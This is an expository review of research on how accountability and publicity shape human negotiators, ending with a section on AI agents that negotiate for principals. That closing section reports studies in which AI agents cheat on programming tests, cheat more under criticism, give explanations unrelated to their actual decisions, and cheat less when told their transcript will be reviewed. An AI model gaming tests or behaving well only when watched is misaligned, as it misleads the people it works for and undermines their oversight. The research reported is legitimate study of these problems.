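Liu, Friedman and Hong tested the idea with Chinese and American negotiators in 2012. Accountability made the Chinese negotiators more concerned about the relationship only when their counterpart belonged to their in-group, which can include relatives, friends or colleagues, depending on the situation. This concern raised fixed-pie perceptions and lowered joint gains.

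*A Dynamic Constructivist Approach to Cross-cultural Negotiation*, a Vanderbilt University dissertation, reports a very similar result from more than 250 simulated business negotiations among Chinese, among Americans, and between the two. The gap between Chinese and American negotiators in how far they saw the talks as a matter of relationships was widest when they were highly accountable and faced an in-group counterpart. That gap in turn affected fixed-pie perceptions and joint gains. The simulations covered 14 social conditions, with about 18 negotiations in each. The design and findings are so close to those of Liu, Friedman and Hong that the two works may share data, so it is safer to count them as one line of evidence.

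Too much goodwill can prevent a trade. In the earlier calculation with two weights, a negotiator gives way on both issues once she values the other side's points more than four times as much as her own. She might value them that much if she thinks her group would be ashamed to see her press an old friend. If both negotiators give way on both issues, they miss the trade.

The higher fixed-pie perceptions are harder to explain. Perhaps negotiators who are anxious not to offend avoid asking which issues the other side cares about most, and so don't learn that their priorities differ.

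### Teammates as an audience in Taiwan

*Toward a Culture-by-Context Perspective on Negotiation* (Gelfand, Brett and colleagues, 2013) compared one-on-one negotiations with negotiations between two-person teams in Taiwan and the United States. It argued that teammates monitor each other, so a team should amplify whatever norm its members share. This is an indirect test of accountability, because teams differ from lone negotiators in more than monitoring.

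The students played chefs and entrepreneurs setting up a catering business, who had to settle four issues. The experimenters scored the *efficiency* of each agreement from 0 to 1. The score is roughly the share of worse agreements among all the other possible agreements that were either better for both sides or worse for both. An agreement scores 1 if no other possible agreement was better for both sides.

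In the first experiment, Taiwanese teams reached an average efficiency of .64 and Taiwanese individuals .90. American teams averaged .86 and American individuals .75, a difference that was not significant. The Taiwanese comparison covers only 15 negotiations, because half of the 30 in Taiwan ended without a deal. The reported p-value of .04 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would roughly double it.

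Eight of the 17 negotiations between Taiwanese individuals ended in deadlock, as did seven of the 13 between Taiwanese teams, compared with about 7 per cent of the American negotiations. These results don't fit the idea that concern for harmony leads people to settle too easily. The experimenters suspected that the Taiwanese students were reluctant to decide because nobody had told them what counted as an acceptable deal.

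In the second experiment, with 244 people, they therefore told everyone to accept nothing below 100 points, and only one negotiation failed. Taiwanese teams again reached less efficient agreements than Taiwanese individuals, and the interaction between country and negotiating in a team or alone was clearer than before (p = .005). American teams again did no better than American individuals, who already reached 97 per cent efficiency.

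The minimum also ruled out meeting in the middle on every issue, a compromise that would have given each side 95 points and that a negotiator anxious to keep the peace might choose. This may be one reason why Taiwanese negotiators did much better in the second experiment, with an average efficiency of .91. Concern for harmony could reduce efficiency more among people who are free to accept any deal.

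Gelfand and colleagues also asked participants how strongly most people in their country believed in harmony. Taiwanese students gave higher ratings than Americans (p = .012), and the analysis gave weak support to the view that this difference explained the poor results of Taiwanese teams. The estimated effect of harmony in teams ranged from large to almost nothing, and the test of whether harmony worsened results more in teams than between individuals was not significant (p = .118).

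### What follows for accountable collectivists

Gelfand and Realo concluded in 1999 that individualists should try to escape their constituents' scrutiny, as earlier researchers had advised everyone to do, but that collectivists might benefit from it. Research on Chinese and Taiwanese negotiators supports the premise that accountability strengthens local norms, but it undermines the advice for collectivists, because the stronger norms led to worse deals. The findings may differ because the students in the 1999 experiment all lived in the United States, and even the Asian Americans among them may have cared less about harmony than students in China or Taiwan. Caring a little more about the other side could help a negotiator who might otherwise push too hard, but caring a lot more could stop her from defending the issues that matter most to her.

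Researchers have not yet tested this possibility. The patent-licence experiment gives some reason to doubt the broader argument, because accountability did not widen the gap between lawyers with hawkish clients and lawyers with dovish ones.

Gelfand and Realo proposed a stricter test, modelled on Benton and Druckman's 1974 experiment. Accountable representatives would receive competitive instructions, cooperative instructions or none, and would negotiate with either a member of their own group or an outsider. If the norm argument is right, collectivists without instructions should act like those told to cooperate if their opponent is from their own group, and perhaps like those told to compete if their opponent is an outsider. Comparing two cultures would take 276 pairs, with 23 in each condition, as many as in the accountable half of their first study.

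## Do teams react to accountability as single negotiators do?

In nearly all the experiments so far, the accountable negotiator had no teammates, but unions, firms and governments often send several people to negotiate. If union members dislike a contract, each official on the bargaining committee can blame the others, so accountability may put less pressure on a committee than on a single official.

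### O'Connor's comparison

In 1997, O'Connor compared teams with solo negotiators under high and low accountability to constituents. Accountable solos became competitive, as they had in earlier experiments, but accountable teams did not. Each team member felt little responsibility for the outcome. Accountable solos also thought they were at a disadvantage before the talks began.

O'Connor's (1994) University of Illinois dissertation, *Negotiation teams*, reported a similar experiment in more detail. It compared solo negotiators with teams that could meet privately and teams that could not, again under high and low accountability. The private meetings made no difference. The two works may describe the same negotiations, so they do not count as independent tests.

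Teams made more self-interested first offers than solos, and high accountability widened the gap. The gap should have narrowed if accountability made solos tougher and left teams unchanged. In the dissertation, accountable solos made lower first offers than teams and felt less advantaged than negotiators in any other condition.

If both works describe the same people, the single negotiators must have shown their toughness later in the talks, perhaps in threats or arguments. In Van Kleef and colleagues' study, marginal group members likewise sent tougher messages without demanding more. Negotiators who feel weak may ask for little and then defend it fiercely.

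After the talks, teams judged the other side's priorities on the integrative issues more accurately than solo negotiators did, but this did not lead to more integrative agreements. Teams did best on those issues when accountability was low. Accountability may therefore have hurt their performance on these issues, even though it did not make them contentious.

### Sharing the blame

O'Connor's explanation is *diffusion of responsibility*, the idea that people feel less responsible for an outcome when others share the responsibility. O'Connor cites, among other works, Darley and Latané's 1968 research, which found that bystanders were less likely to help in an emergency when they believed that others had noticed it too.

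The watched negotiator in the earlier example settled for an even split worth 250 points, because losing 60 points for each of three concessions cut the value of a 400-point trade to 220. If a team of three divides the blame equally, each member loses 20 points per concession. The trade is then worth 340 points to each member, more than the even split, so the team looks for it.

The team chooses the trade over the even split only if its members divide the blame but not the credit. If each member also counts only a third of the points, the trade is worth about 73 to her and the even split about 83, so the team settles for the even split, as the single negotiator did.

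People seem to treat credit and blame differently. *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain* cites research in which team members overestimated their own contribution to successes but blamed others for failures. As the title indicates, sharing responsibility also weakened people's sense that they had caused the outcome.

Less responsibility could also make a team more aggressive. *Hierarchical Team Structures Limit Joint Gain in Interteam Negotiations* (Doyle, Chung and colleagues, 2023) describes team membership as a "shield of anonymity" that lets people do things they might otherwise avoid. A union official may threaten a strike more readily if the employer will resent the whole committee instead of her. Sharing responsibility therefore makes teams milder only if it reduces their fear of constituents more than their embarrassment at treating the other side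 badly.

O'Connor also suggested that the accountable solo negotiators competed because they felt at a disadvantage. If so, telling a solo negotiator that her side has the stronger position should make her less competitive, even though she alone will answer for the deal. It should make little difference if she competes because the responsibility is hers alone.

### Do teams bargain differently anyway?

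Accountability might also affect teams less because they understand the negotiation better, or because they are already competitive. The three explanations make different predictions.

| Why accountability has less effect on teams | How teams bargain when they answer to nobody | What happens if constituents judge each member separately |
|---|---|---|
| Members share the blame | Much like unaccountable solos | The team becomes more contentious |
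| Teams understand the negotiation better | They find more trades than solos | Little changes |
| Teams are competitive already | About as hard as accountable solos | Little changes |

*Team negotiation* (Thompson, Peterson and Brodt, 1996) provides the best-known evidence that teams understand more. When at least one side was a team, the two sides exchanged more information, judged each other's interests more accurately and earned a higher joint profit. Both teams and solo negotiators believed that a team had an advantage over a solo opponent, but the results did not show one.

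Part of teams' advantage may come from having more people. If one negotiator in four thinks to ask what the other side needs, a team of three has a 58 per cent chance of including somebody who does, even if its members don't help each other. Hüffmeier, Zerres and colleagues (2019) examined this possibility across three negotiations in *Strong or Weak Synergy?*, comparing each team with the best of an equal number of people who had negotiated separately. They concluded that the teams' advantage was due to one person asking about interests. In most of their analyses, individuals ended up on better terms with the other side than teams did.

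Better understanding does not easily explain O'Connor's result, because the teams in the dissertation understood more but did not reach better agreements overall. Gelfand and colleagues also found no significant advantage for American teams, and suggest that their four-issue exercise was too simple to show one, since most earlier experiments used eight issues.

More evidence supports the view that teams are already competitive. Gelfand and colleagues cite research in which teams set higher goals and behaved more competitively than solo negotiators, and Doyle and colleagues cite experiments in which teams trusted each other less. The self-interested first offers in O'Connor's dissertation also fit this view. A team that starts out demanding has less room to become tougher when it becomes accountable.

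Teams also walk away more readily than solo negotiators, at least when no deal is the best outcome. *Avoiding the Agreement Trap* reports an experiment on a real-estate sale in which the two sides' interests were so far apart that both did best by not agreeing. Teams of two and three were significantly more likely than solos to end without a deal. This could reflect either competitiveness or good judgement. Gelfand and colleagues' first experiment points towards judgement, because teams and solos deadlocked about equally often when good deals were available. But too few of the American negotiations failed for this to settle the question.

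O'Connor's strongest evidence for diffusion is that team members felt little responsibility. But they may have felt less responsible and behaved less contentiously for unrelated reasons. To show that feeling less responsible made them less contentious, an experimenter would have to change how responsible the members feel without changing anything else about the team.

### Other accountable teams

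Few researchers have studied accountable teams since O'Connor's article. In the same year, Peterson and Thompson (1997), in *Negotiation teamwork*, had teams of friends negotiate against teams of strangers. Strangers took a larger share of the joint profit than friends when teams answered to a supervisor, compared with when teams negotiated only for themselves. The strangers also felt most united, and the friends least united, when they had a supervisor.

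Answering to a supervisor changed how the two teams divided the profit, which should not have happened if people in teams simply stopped feeling responsible. But the strangers may have gotten a larger share either because they pushed harder or because the friends gave way. The experiment included no solo negotiators, so it does not show whether a supervisor affects teams less than individuals. The friends were more concerned than the strangers with protecting their relationship, so they may have worried about each other more than about the supervisor.

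Lingo, Fisher and McGinn (2012), in *Negotiation Processes As Sources of (And Solutions To) Interorganizational Conflict*, compared people negotiating for themselves, single agents who each represented a team of three, and whole teams of three. The 108 participants played a town council and a logging company negotiating five issues. Single agents were most often in lopsided talks, for instance with one side haggling while the other tried to cooperate. Teams more often changed their approach partway through. In some teams, one member pushed hard while another made conciliatory remarks that brought the two sides back together.

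This suggests that teams might also handle pressure better because they can divide the work of being firm and being friendly, while a single agent has to do both. The three kinds of negotiator did not differ significantly in their results or in how competitive they thought the talks had been. But with about 33 negotiations, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the kind of negotiator explained about a quarter of the variation. Lingo and colleagues also did not vary how accountable the agents and teams were.

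Being in a group does not stop accountability from making people more competitive when they must answer for their own choices. Wildschut and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which members of a group sat in separate rooms and played a prisoner's dilemma against another group. Those who expected to discuss their decisions with their own group afterwards competed more than those who expected to leave without meeting it. Wildschut and colleagues found something similar among the women in their own experiment who expected to meet their teammates. In both experiments, players made their own choices and had to explain them, so they had nobody to share the blame with. Unlike a bargaining team, however, they never had to agree on a joint position.

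### Judging the committee or each official

If diffusion is the cause, a committee should negotiate more flexibly when constituents judge it as one body than when they judge each official individually. No published negotiation experiment appears to have tested this. The closest evidence comes from research on *groupthink*, the tendency of a close-knit group to agree without properly examining its options.

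In *Managing Group Decision Making Processes*, Kroon, Hart and van Kreveld (1991) gave 140 Dutch students a problem of the kind that groups are tempted to avoid. Some students expected to answer individually for the decision, some expected to answer as a group, and some did not expect to answer for it at all. Groups that expected to answer collectively showed less groupthink than groups that answered to nobody. Individual accountability reduced groupthink further because, as Kroon and colleagues had predicted, it stopped members from using the group to avoid personal responsibility.

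Collective accountability therefore seems to have a weaker effect, but it still has some. Accountable groups in the Dutch study also found it harder to reach a consensus, and they made less risky decisions. A union committee whose officials will each have to defend the contract might likewise spot a bad clause it would otherwise have missed, but it might also argue for so long that the employer withdraws the offer.

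A test in negotiation would need teams that answer to nobody, teams that answer as a body and teams whose members answer individually, along with accountable and unaccountable solo negotiators. Kroon, Van Kreveld and Rabbie (1992) offer a model in *Group Versus Individual Decision Making*, which compared groups with individuals and distinguished the two kinds of group accountability. The number of participants required may be one reason why nobody has run such a test in bargaining. An experimenter would need about 65 negotiations in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of .24, the average Druckman found for representing a group. With three people on each side, the three team conditions alone would take 1,170 participants.

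Constituents who judged officials one by one would also have to look at how each one behaved, because a committee brings back a single contract. They might sit in on the talks or ask who proposed what. If they want their officials to be tough, each official then has a reason to be seen opposing concessions. The committee could miss a good trade that all its officials privately favour because none of them wants to be known for suggesting it.

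The way a team divides authority may also matter. In four studies, Doyle and colleagues found that teams with a formal leader reached lower joint outcomes than teams of equals. They attribute this to poorer discussion within the team, which strengthened members' fixed-pie perceptions. A leader also gives constituents one person to blame, but the studies examined hierarchy, not accountability, so they do not show whether blame played a part. If it did, a union's chief negotiator could still bargain as if she were alone, even when the union judges its committee as one body.

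## Does bargaining in public make representatives posture?

In laboratory experiments, negotiators whose constituents watched them made more threats and earned less. Parliaments, diplomats and unions have to decide in advance whether outsiders may attend their talks or read the record. Economists and political scientists have asked whether openness gives representatives a reason to *posture*, meaning to take a harder line than they think wise in order to impress their constituents.

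### A demand that proves loyalty

In the model from David Stasavage's *Open-Door or Closed-Door* (2004), two representatives bargain, each for a public that isn't sure whose interests its representative serves. One makes a proposal, and the other accepts or rejects it. If the publics can see the positions their representatives take, a representative may refuse to compromise just to show loyalty, even when a milder position would have brought a deal.

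For example, suppose members think their union official is equally likely to be loyal or too friendly with the employer. The employer can afford a raise of 5 per cent half of the time and only 4 per cent otherwise. The official knows which, but the members don't. A loyal official who bargains honestly asks for whatever the employer can afford, while a disloyal official always asks for 4 per cent.

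Disloyal officials ask for 4 twice as often as loyal ones, so members who see their official ask for 4 should lower their estimate of the chance that she is loyal from 50 to 33 per cent. If they see her ask for 5, they can be sure she is loyal. A loyal official whose employer can afford only 4 will therefore look suspect if she asks for 4 and gets the deal, but she will lose the deal if she asks for 5 to look loyal.

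When talks are private, members learn only the terms of the deal, or that there wasn't one. Suppose the employer makes the proposal half of the time, offering 4 per cent, and either kind of official accepts. Suppose also that talks sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the official. A deal at 4 per cent is then weaker evidence against her, and members can infer nothing about her loyalty from a failure.

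| What members learn | Chance she is loyal if she asks for 4 | Chance she is loyal if she asks for 5 and the talks fail | What she gains by asking for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her proposal | 33% | 100% | 67 points |
| Only the result | 43% | 50% | 7 points |

If the representative loses 10 units when the deal fails and gains 0.3 units for each percentage point of the members' trust, posturing in public gains her 20 units in trust and loses her 10 from the failed deal. In private, posturing would gain her only 2 units, so she asks for 4 and gets the deal.

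Secrecy, though, lets a disloyal official settle for 4 when the employer could have paid 5, with little chance that her members will find out. If bargaining is public and every loyal official demands 5, members can tell that anyone who asks for less is disloyal and replace her. But a disloyal official who wants to keep her post may also demand 5, and then members lose deals without learning whom to trust.

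The harm done by openness also depends on how much members trust their official to begin with. If they are 95 per cent sure of her, seeing her ask for 4 lowers their confidence only to about 90 per cent. She would gain less than 3 units by posturing, so honest bargaining is still possible in public. This fits the earlier experiments in which negotiators who felt that their constituents distrusted them made tougher demands.

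Doubts about a negotiator's competence can lead to posturing, just as doubts about loyalty can. In Fingleton and Raith's *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, constituents don't know how well their negotiator reads the other side. When they can watch the talks, less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively than they would behind closed doors, to seem skilled.

Toughness in public is not always posturing, because being watched can give a representative more leverage. In the model of *Open- versus closed-door negotiations*, constituents who follow the talks can call them off after a rejected offer. This gives the other side more to lose by rejecting an offer, so the representative can demand more. A union official who bargains harder in front of her members may be using that leverage.

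### Making the other side look bad

Stasavage's representatives try to improve their own reputations, but in *The Politics of Blame* (Groseclose and McCarty 2000), Congress tries to damage the president's. Congress sends the president a bill, which he signs or vetoes. Voters don't know how extreme he is. He wants to look moderate and Congress wants him to look extreme, so Congress sometimes sends a bill it knows he will veto, even though both would have preferred a compromise to no new law.

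Suppose a compromise would be worth 3 points to each side. Congress instead sends a popular bill, and this president would lose 5 points by signing it. He vetoes it, and voters conclude that he is more extreme than they thought, so he loses 4 points and Congress gains 4. Congress does better than it would have with the compromise, but the two sides together end up with 0 points instead of 6.

Here each side knows exactly what the other would accept, and the talks fail because the audience watching them doesn't. Similarly, an employer might offer a union official a deal that sounds generous but contains a clause she can't accept, hoping her members will blame her for refusing.

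Groseclose and McCarty tested one prediction of the model with data from 1956 to 1992. After a president vetoed a major bill, his approval rating fell by about two percentage points, roughly twice the effect of a one-point drop in GDP. This supports the claim that vetoes hurt presidents politically. It is weaker evidence that Congress provokes vetoes, because voters could dislike a veto whatever Congress's reason for writing the bill.

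### Seeing what she did or how it turned out

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, argues that showing people what their representative does is likely to do harm, while showing them the consequences is not. In his model, an expert of unknown ability acts for someone who will later judge that ability.

One of Prat's numerical examples can be applied to bargaining. When an employer refuses to go higher, half of the time it is a bluff. Each negotiator has a hunch about whether the employer is bluffing and must decide whether to hold out or settle. Half of all negotiators are able. Their hunches are always right when the employer is bluffing, but no better than chance when the employer means it. The other negotiators' hunches are no better than chance in either case. No negotiator knows which kind she is.

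If members see what she did and later learn whether the employer was bluffing, they judge her as follows.

| | The employer was bluffing | The employer meant it |
|---|---|---|
| **She held out** | 67% likely to be able | 50% likely to be able |
| **She settled** | Certainly not able | 50% likely to be able |

Holding out never makes a negotiator look worse to her members than settling, and sometimes makes her look better. So she holds out even when her hunch is to settle, and is right only half the time. Her members also learn nothing about her, because every negotiator does the same.

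If members learn only whether their representative made the right choice, and not what she chose, she does best to follow her hunch. She is then right five times out of eight. Members can also judge her a little better, rating her 60 per cent likely to be able after a success and 33 per cent after a failure.

In Prat's model, negotiators being watched are drawn to whatever people expect an able negotiator to do, which need not be tough. If able negotiators were instead better at recognising employers who were not bluffing, negotiators being watched would always settle. People in Tetlock's experiments wanted to please a known audience for a similar reason, which may explain why process accountability worked best, both there and in bargaining, when nobody knew what the evaluators wanted to see.

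Prat's remedy, which is to show people the results but not the actions, is hard to apply to a wage negotiation because the contract shows members much of what their official did. It suits investment funds better, since investors can see the return without following every trade. Fox and Van Weelden also show, in *Costly transparency*, that revealing consequences can do harm when one mistake does more damage than another. Suppose the employer is 60 per cent likely to be bluffing, and members would lose 10 points from a pointless strike and 2 from settling too early. An official who wants to be proved right holds out, because the employer is probably bluffing. Members then lose 4 points on average, compared with 1.2 if the official settles.

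### When the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

The best-known test of these ideas comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States. Seven governors and twelve regional bank presidents take part in its meetings, and twelve of the nineteen vote. Staff had taped the meetings for years, but nearly all the members believed the tapes were erased. In October 1993, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that transcripts had survived, and the committee soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought the public would never read it with what they said when they expected publication.

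Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that Federal Reserve committee members became less likely to speak against Greenspan's proposals once they knew that transcripts of their meetings would be published. This is the opposite of posturing, probably because the members wanted to look competent and disagreement among experts casts doubt on all of them, whereas a union official wants to look loyal and does so by disagreeing with the employer.

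The counts in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2007) cover 32 meetings before the change and 32 after it. They include only voting members, who gave 325 opinions before the change and 320 after.

| | 1989–92 | 1994–97 |
|---|---|---|
| Governors who spoke against the proposal | 17 | 5 |
| Regional presidents who spoke against it | 31 | 22 |
| Votes against it, all members | 35 | 13 |

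The last row is a problem for the simplest explanation. The committee had always published its votes, so publishing the transcripts should not have changed them. Yet votes against the chairman fell by 63 per cent, while spoken disagreement fell by only 44 per cent, so something else must have reduced disagreement as well. Meade and Stasavage adjusted for economic conditions in *The cost of central bank transparency* and report that releasing the transcripts had no effect on votes but still reduced spoken disagreement. Their conclusion therefore depends on how good that adjustment was.

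Swank and colleagues suggest that members had moved their arguments to private meetings beforehand, as Greenspan had predicted when he opposed publication. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, later wrote that the chairman visited governors before the committee met, and that a Monday meeting of the Board had much more real discussion than the recorded committee meeting. The regional presidents didn't attend those meetings, which would explain why open disagreement fell by 71 per cent among governors but by only 29 per cent among presidents. If members settle their disputes in advance, both the debate and the vote show less disagreement.

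But Meyer arrived after the change, so his account can't show that publication caused the private meetings. The Clinton administration was also appointing governors with more academic backgrounds at the time, and they may have agreed with Greenspan more often.

Members of the Federal Open Market Committee disagreed with Greenspan more often in discussion than in their votes. According to the corrected figures for Meade (2005), *The FOMC*, 11.8 per cent of voters' statements on interest rates disagreed with him, against 7.5 per cent of votes. The paper originally put the figure for statements at 28 per cent, so the gap is smaller than it first seemed. Some members objected aloud and then voted for the proposal, which the voting record alone doesn't show.

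### Fewer questions and more numbers

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to analyse what the 19 members serving in late 1993 said in the four years before and the four years after the Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts of the committee's meetings. In the interest-rate debate, each member spoke about 30 per cent more words after the change and cited 45 per cent more numbers, but made 16 per cent fewer separate statements and asked 29 per cent fewer questions. Members seem to have started reading out prepared speeches instead of talking to each other.

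Editing could explain some of this, because the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993 and may have removed short interjections. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with veterans at the same meetings. Newcomers have more to prove to the outside world, so publicity should affect them more. Compared with colleagues who had 20 more years at the Fed, newcomers cut their questions in the policy debate by a further 52 per cent of the earlier average and became less likely to disagree with Greenspan.

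Newcomers also prepared more. In the opening discussion of the economy, which members could prepare for, they cited more data and raised a wider range of topics. Their colleagues, including Greenspan, then became more likely to take up the subjects newcomers raised. Hansen and colleagues conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as the new reluctance to disagree.

The fall in questions is the more worrying result for a negotiator, because the two sides find trades by asking questions. A union official who knows her members will read the transcript might bring better figures on the firm's profits but never ask whether the employer cares more about pay or shifts.

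### Did publicity lead to better decisions?

In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) studied 5,570 recommendations that members made at 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. They too found that disagreement fell after publication, by about ten percentage points among governors and two to four among regional presidents.

They also estimated how often members recommended the right policy, whereas earlier studies of the committee's openness had focused on dissent. Over the whole period, members were more likely to be right with public transcripts than with secret ones, although secrecy did better in booms and openness in recessions. The main reason was that members who wanted to seem competent and unbiased suppressed their own leanings towards high or low rates. These estimates are less certain than the simple counts because they rely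 on a model to infer from members' recommendations whether the economy needed higher or lower rates.

The regional presidents are the members who most resemble representatives with constituents. Before 1993, there was no clear relationship between their interest rate recommendations and unemployment in their own regions. Once the transcripts were public, their recommendations followed regional unemployment much more closely. A typical president recommended a rate about 0.14 points above the one the committee adopted when regional unemployment was three points below the national rate, and about 0.14 points below it when regional unemployment was a little over three points above the national rate.

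This could reflect real loyalty to constituents or an attempt to look loyal, and the figures can't separate the two. The researchers estimate that larger differences between regions increased policy errors when the transcripts were public but had no effect when they were secret. Publishing the transcripts may therefore have given local interests more weight, even as it curbed members' personal leanings.

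### Ministers in the European Union

The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states negotiate laws, is a setting closer to ordinary bargaining. As *Negotiating with your mouth full* describes, these talks were largely closed until the 2000s, and the Council now streams its deliberations on laws live.

Cross found in *Striking a pose* that negotiators opened with more extreme positions when outsiders could see them. Stasavage's model predicts this, and in an experiment by Roloff and Campion, accountable bargainers also made more extreme first offers.

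Hagemann and Franchino, in *Transparency vs efficiency*, seem to disagree. They examined the Council of the European Union's work on legislation from 1999 to 2014 and interviewed 23 senior officials in Brussels. They found that publishing records of the negotiations did not lead to deadlock or make the talks longer. In their model, publication helps because governments often don't know what the others really want, and the records give them better information.

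Both findings can be true, since Cross studied where the talks began and Hagemann and Franchino studied how they ended. Ministers may open with a speech for the voters at home, which the other ministers know how to discount. Experienced negotiators who meet every month can probably discount such speeches more easily than students who meet once. People who warn that openness harms "efficiency" might also mean different things by it. As LSE's *The trade-off between transparency and efficiency in EU decision-making* (2019) points out, they might mean slower decisions, less room for compromise, or negotiators who stop putting things in writing. Counting delays would not measure the last of these.

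Cross's finding is also the more secure of the two. The Council's General Secretariat releases the records and is more likely to censor them when a negotiation is controversial. Easy negotiations are therefore more likely to be public, which could make openness look more harmless than it is. But censorship would make extreme positions in public talks harder to find, so it can't easily explain Cross's result.

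Ministers may also want to avoid blame from voters at home. The need for a vote in a national parliament limits them separately, whether or not anybody watched the talks.

### Letting the members in

Some union organisers think openness makes negotiators stronger. In *Rules to Win By* (2023), Jane McAlevey and Abby Lawlor argue that unions should open bargaining to every worker the contract will cover. Workers in the room can see how the employer treats their proposals, and the employer can see how many workers care about the result. If this makes it riskier for the employer to refuse an offer, the effect is similar to the one described in *Open- versus closed-door negotiations*.

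Stasavage's logic doesn't necessarily count against letting members watch the talks. In the example above, the official postured because members could see her demand but not what the employer could afford. If they sit through the talks and read the employer's accounts, they know when 4 per cent is the limit. Asking for 4 then doesn't make them doubt her, and asking for 5 shows only that she is willing to lose the deal. A public that sees only the opening speeches is worse off than one that sees everything or one that sees only the contract.

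Knowing the facts doesn't solve the problem in Prat's example, however. The members find out whether the employer was bluffing, but they still give their negotiator the wrong incentive, because they believe that able negotiators hold out.

McAlevey and Lawlor's case studies of union campaigns show that unions can bargain in front of many members and still reach agreements, which is evidence against the claim that open talks must break down. But a union that can fill a room with workers usually has strong support already, and might have won as much in private. A fair test would compare unions of similar strength that did and did not open their talks.

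Agranov and Tergiman's laboratory experiment, *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, provides some evidence of another benefit of openness. Participants competing for a share could communicate publicly or privately, and they used private messages to win favours from those in power and make deals at others' expense. When the experimenters required all communication to be public, competition fell and outcomes became more equal.

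The experiment doesn't test posturing, because the messages became visible to the other bargainers, not to constituents who might judge them. It is relevant to a union with several factions, though. An employer who can talk privately to the skilled workers might offer them a larger raise if they drop the night shift's demands. That offer is much harder to make when every worker can attend the negotiations.

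## What would logging and review do to an AI agent that negotiates for someone?

Companies and individuals have begun to let AI agents bargain for them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes services that call companies to dispute a customer's bills. Such an agent is usually a *language model* connected to software that sends its messages and carries out its decisions. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies.

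The software can keep a *log* of every message, offer and action. A freelance designer who lets an AI delegate negotiate her fee is its principal, and she can read the log afterwards to see how it arrived at the price. Her review resembles the questioning that a union official faces from members. But that questioning makes the official bargain harder because she cares what the members think of her and what they can do to her, and a language model may not respond to either.

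### How each cause could reach an AI delegate

During a negotiation, a language model produces its replies from its input, including its instructions and the messages so far, using habits it acquired in training. Between negotiations, the developer can retrain the model, and the principal can rewrite its instructions or switch to another model.

A log that nobody mentions to the agent can't change what it does during the talks, only what people do with the agent later. Telling the agent in its instructions that the principal will read the log could change its behaviour immediately. This is an inference from how such systems work, not a finding from experiments on negotiation.

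| What can make people tougher | How it could reach an AI delegate |
|---|---|
| Constituents control the reward | Mainly through training, before the talks |
| Fear of a bad evaluation | A warning in the instructions, or replacement after a bad review |
| Having to justify the deal | A request for an explanation, if it comes before the talks |
| Being watched | A notice that somebody is watching or will read the log |
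| Guessing what constituents want | Habits from training, wherever the instructions leave a gap |

Constituents in the experiments controlled lottery tickets and bonuses. A language model can't spend either, so a promise of payment is only text to it. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested such promises on a small model, Mistral 7B. The model's average performance score fell from 5.11 to 5.01 when the instructions offered money and to 4.99 when they threatened punishment, although it had rated its own motivation higher in both cases before the task. The drop of about 2 per cent is too small to matter much, and larger models may react differently.

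Rewards have a much stronger effect in training, where developers score a model's output and adjust the model to make high-scoring output more common. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared a model acting as a buyer before and after this kind of training. Against a seller who pleaded for a higher price, the trained model scored .70 on a measure of how well it bargained, and the untrained one .15. Against an insulting seller, the scores were .50 and .05. The training made the model a harder bargainer, but the reward came from the developer, not from anyone the model would later represent.

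Threats and criticism can affect AI agents differently. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave AI agents small programming tasks in which one test contradicted the specification, so an agent could pass every test only by cheating. Three of the five models in the main experiment cheated, in 68 per cent of runs without pressure and 67 per cent when the instructions threatened them with shutdown. Criticism for repeated failure raised the rate to 86 per cent. A principal who fills the instructions with complaints about earlier deals may therefore get more rule-breaking.

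Replacing agents can matter even if the prospect of being replaced doesn't change how any agent behaves. A principal who keeps whichever version looks toughest in the log selects for toughness, as the voters in the climate game did.

Having to justify a deal can influence the talks only if the agent knows from the start that it will have to. If the designer asks for an explanation only after the contract is signed, the answer may inform her but can't affect the price. The explanation may also be unreliable. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that agents' statements about who was responsible for a decision had little to do with how they had compromised, and it warns against relying on them for oversight.

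Experimenters can separate the effects of being watched and being judged more easily in AI agents than in people, because they only have to change a sentence in the instructions. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates on whether AI has consciousness, each among four agents based on GPT-5.2. When the instructions said that people were observing and evaluating the agents, their vocabulary became about 25 per cent more varied over the debate. The increase was 22 per cent with an automated AI evaluator and 18 per cent with an audience of researchers who would not evaluate them. Having an audience made the agents write longer messages, while evaluation made their vocabulary more varied.

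These are changes in wording, and a negotiator can change her wording without changing her price, as marginal group members did in Van Kleef and colleagues' work. The difference between human and AI evaluators is also small for groups of 20 debates.

Representatives without instructions tend to assume that their constituents want to win. An AI delegate without instructions has only its training to go on, so its principal gets whatever bargaining habits the supplier's model has. Those habits differ between companies. Liang and Xu gave models from three companies the same instructions and had copies of each model bargain with each other. On average, buyers got 40 per cent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models.

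### What happens when an agent learns that someone will review its work?

Nobody seems to have published a negotiation experiment that varies only whether an AI agent learns of a review. The closest evidence is about cheating on programming tasks. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 tasks with a test that no correct program could pass, so any run that passed had cheated. Ghosh then repeated the same 60 tasks with one sentence added to the instructions.

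| Sentence added to the instructions | Runs with cheating, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript to check for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work and the test results afterwards | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
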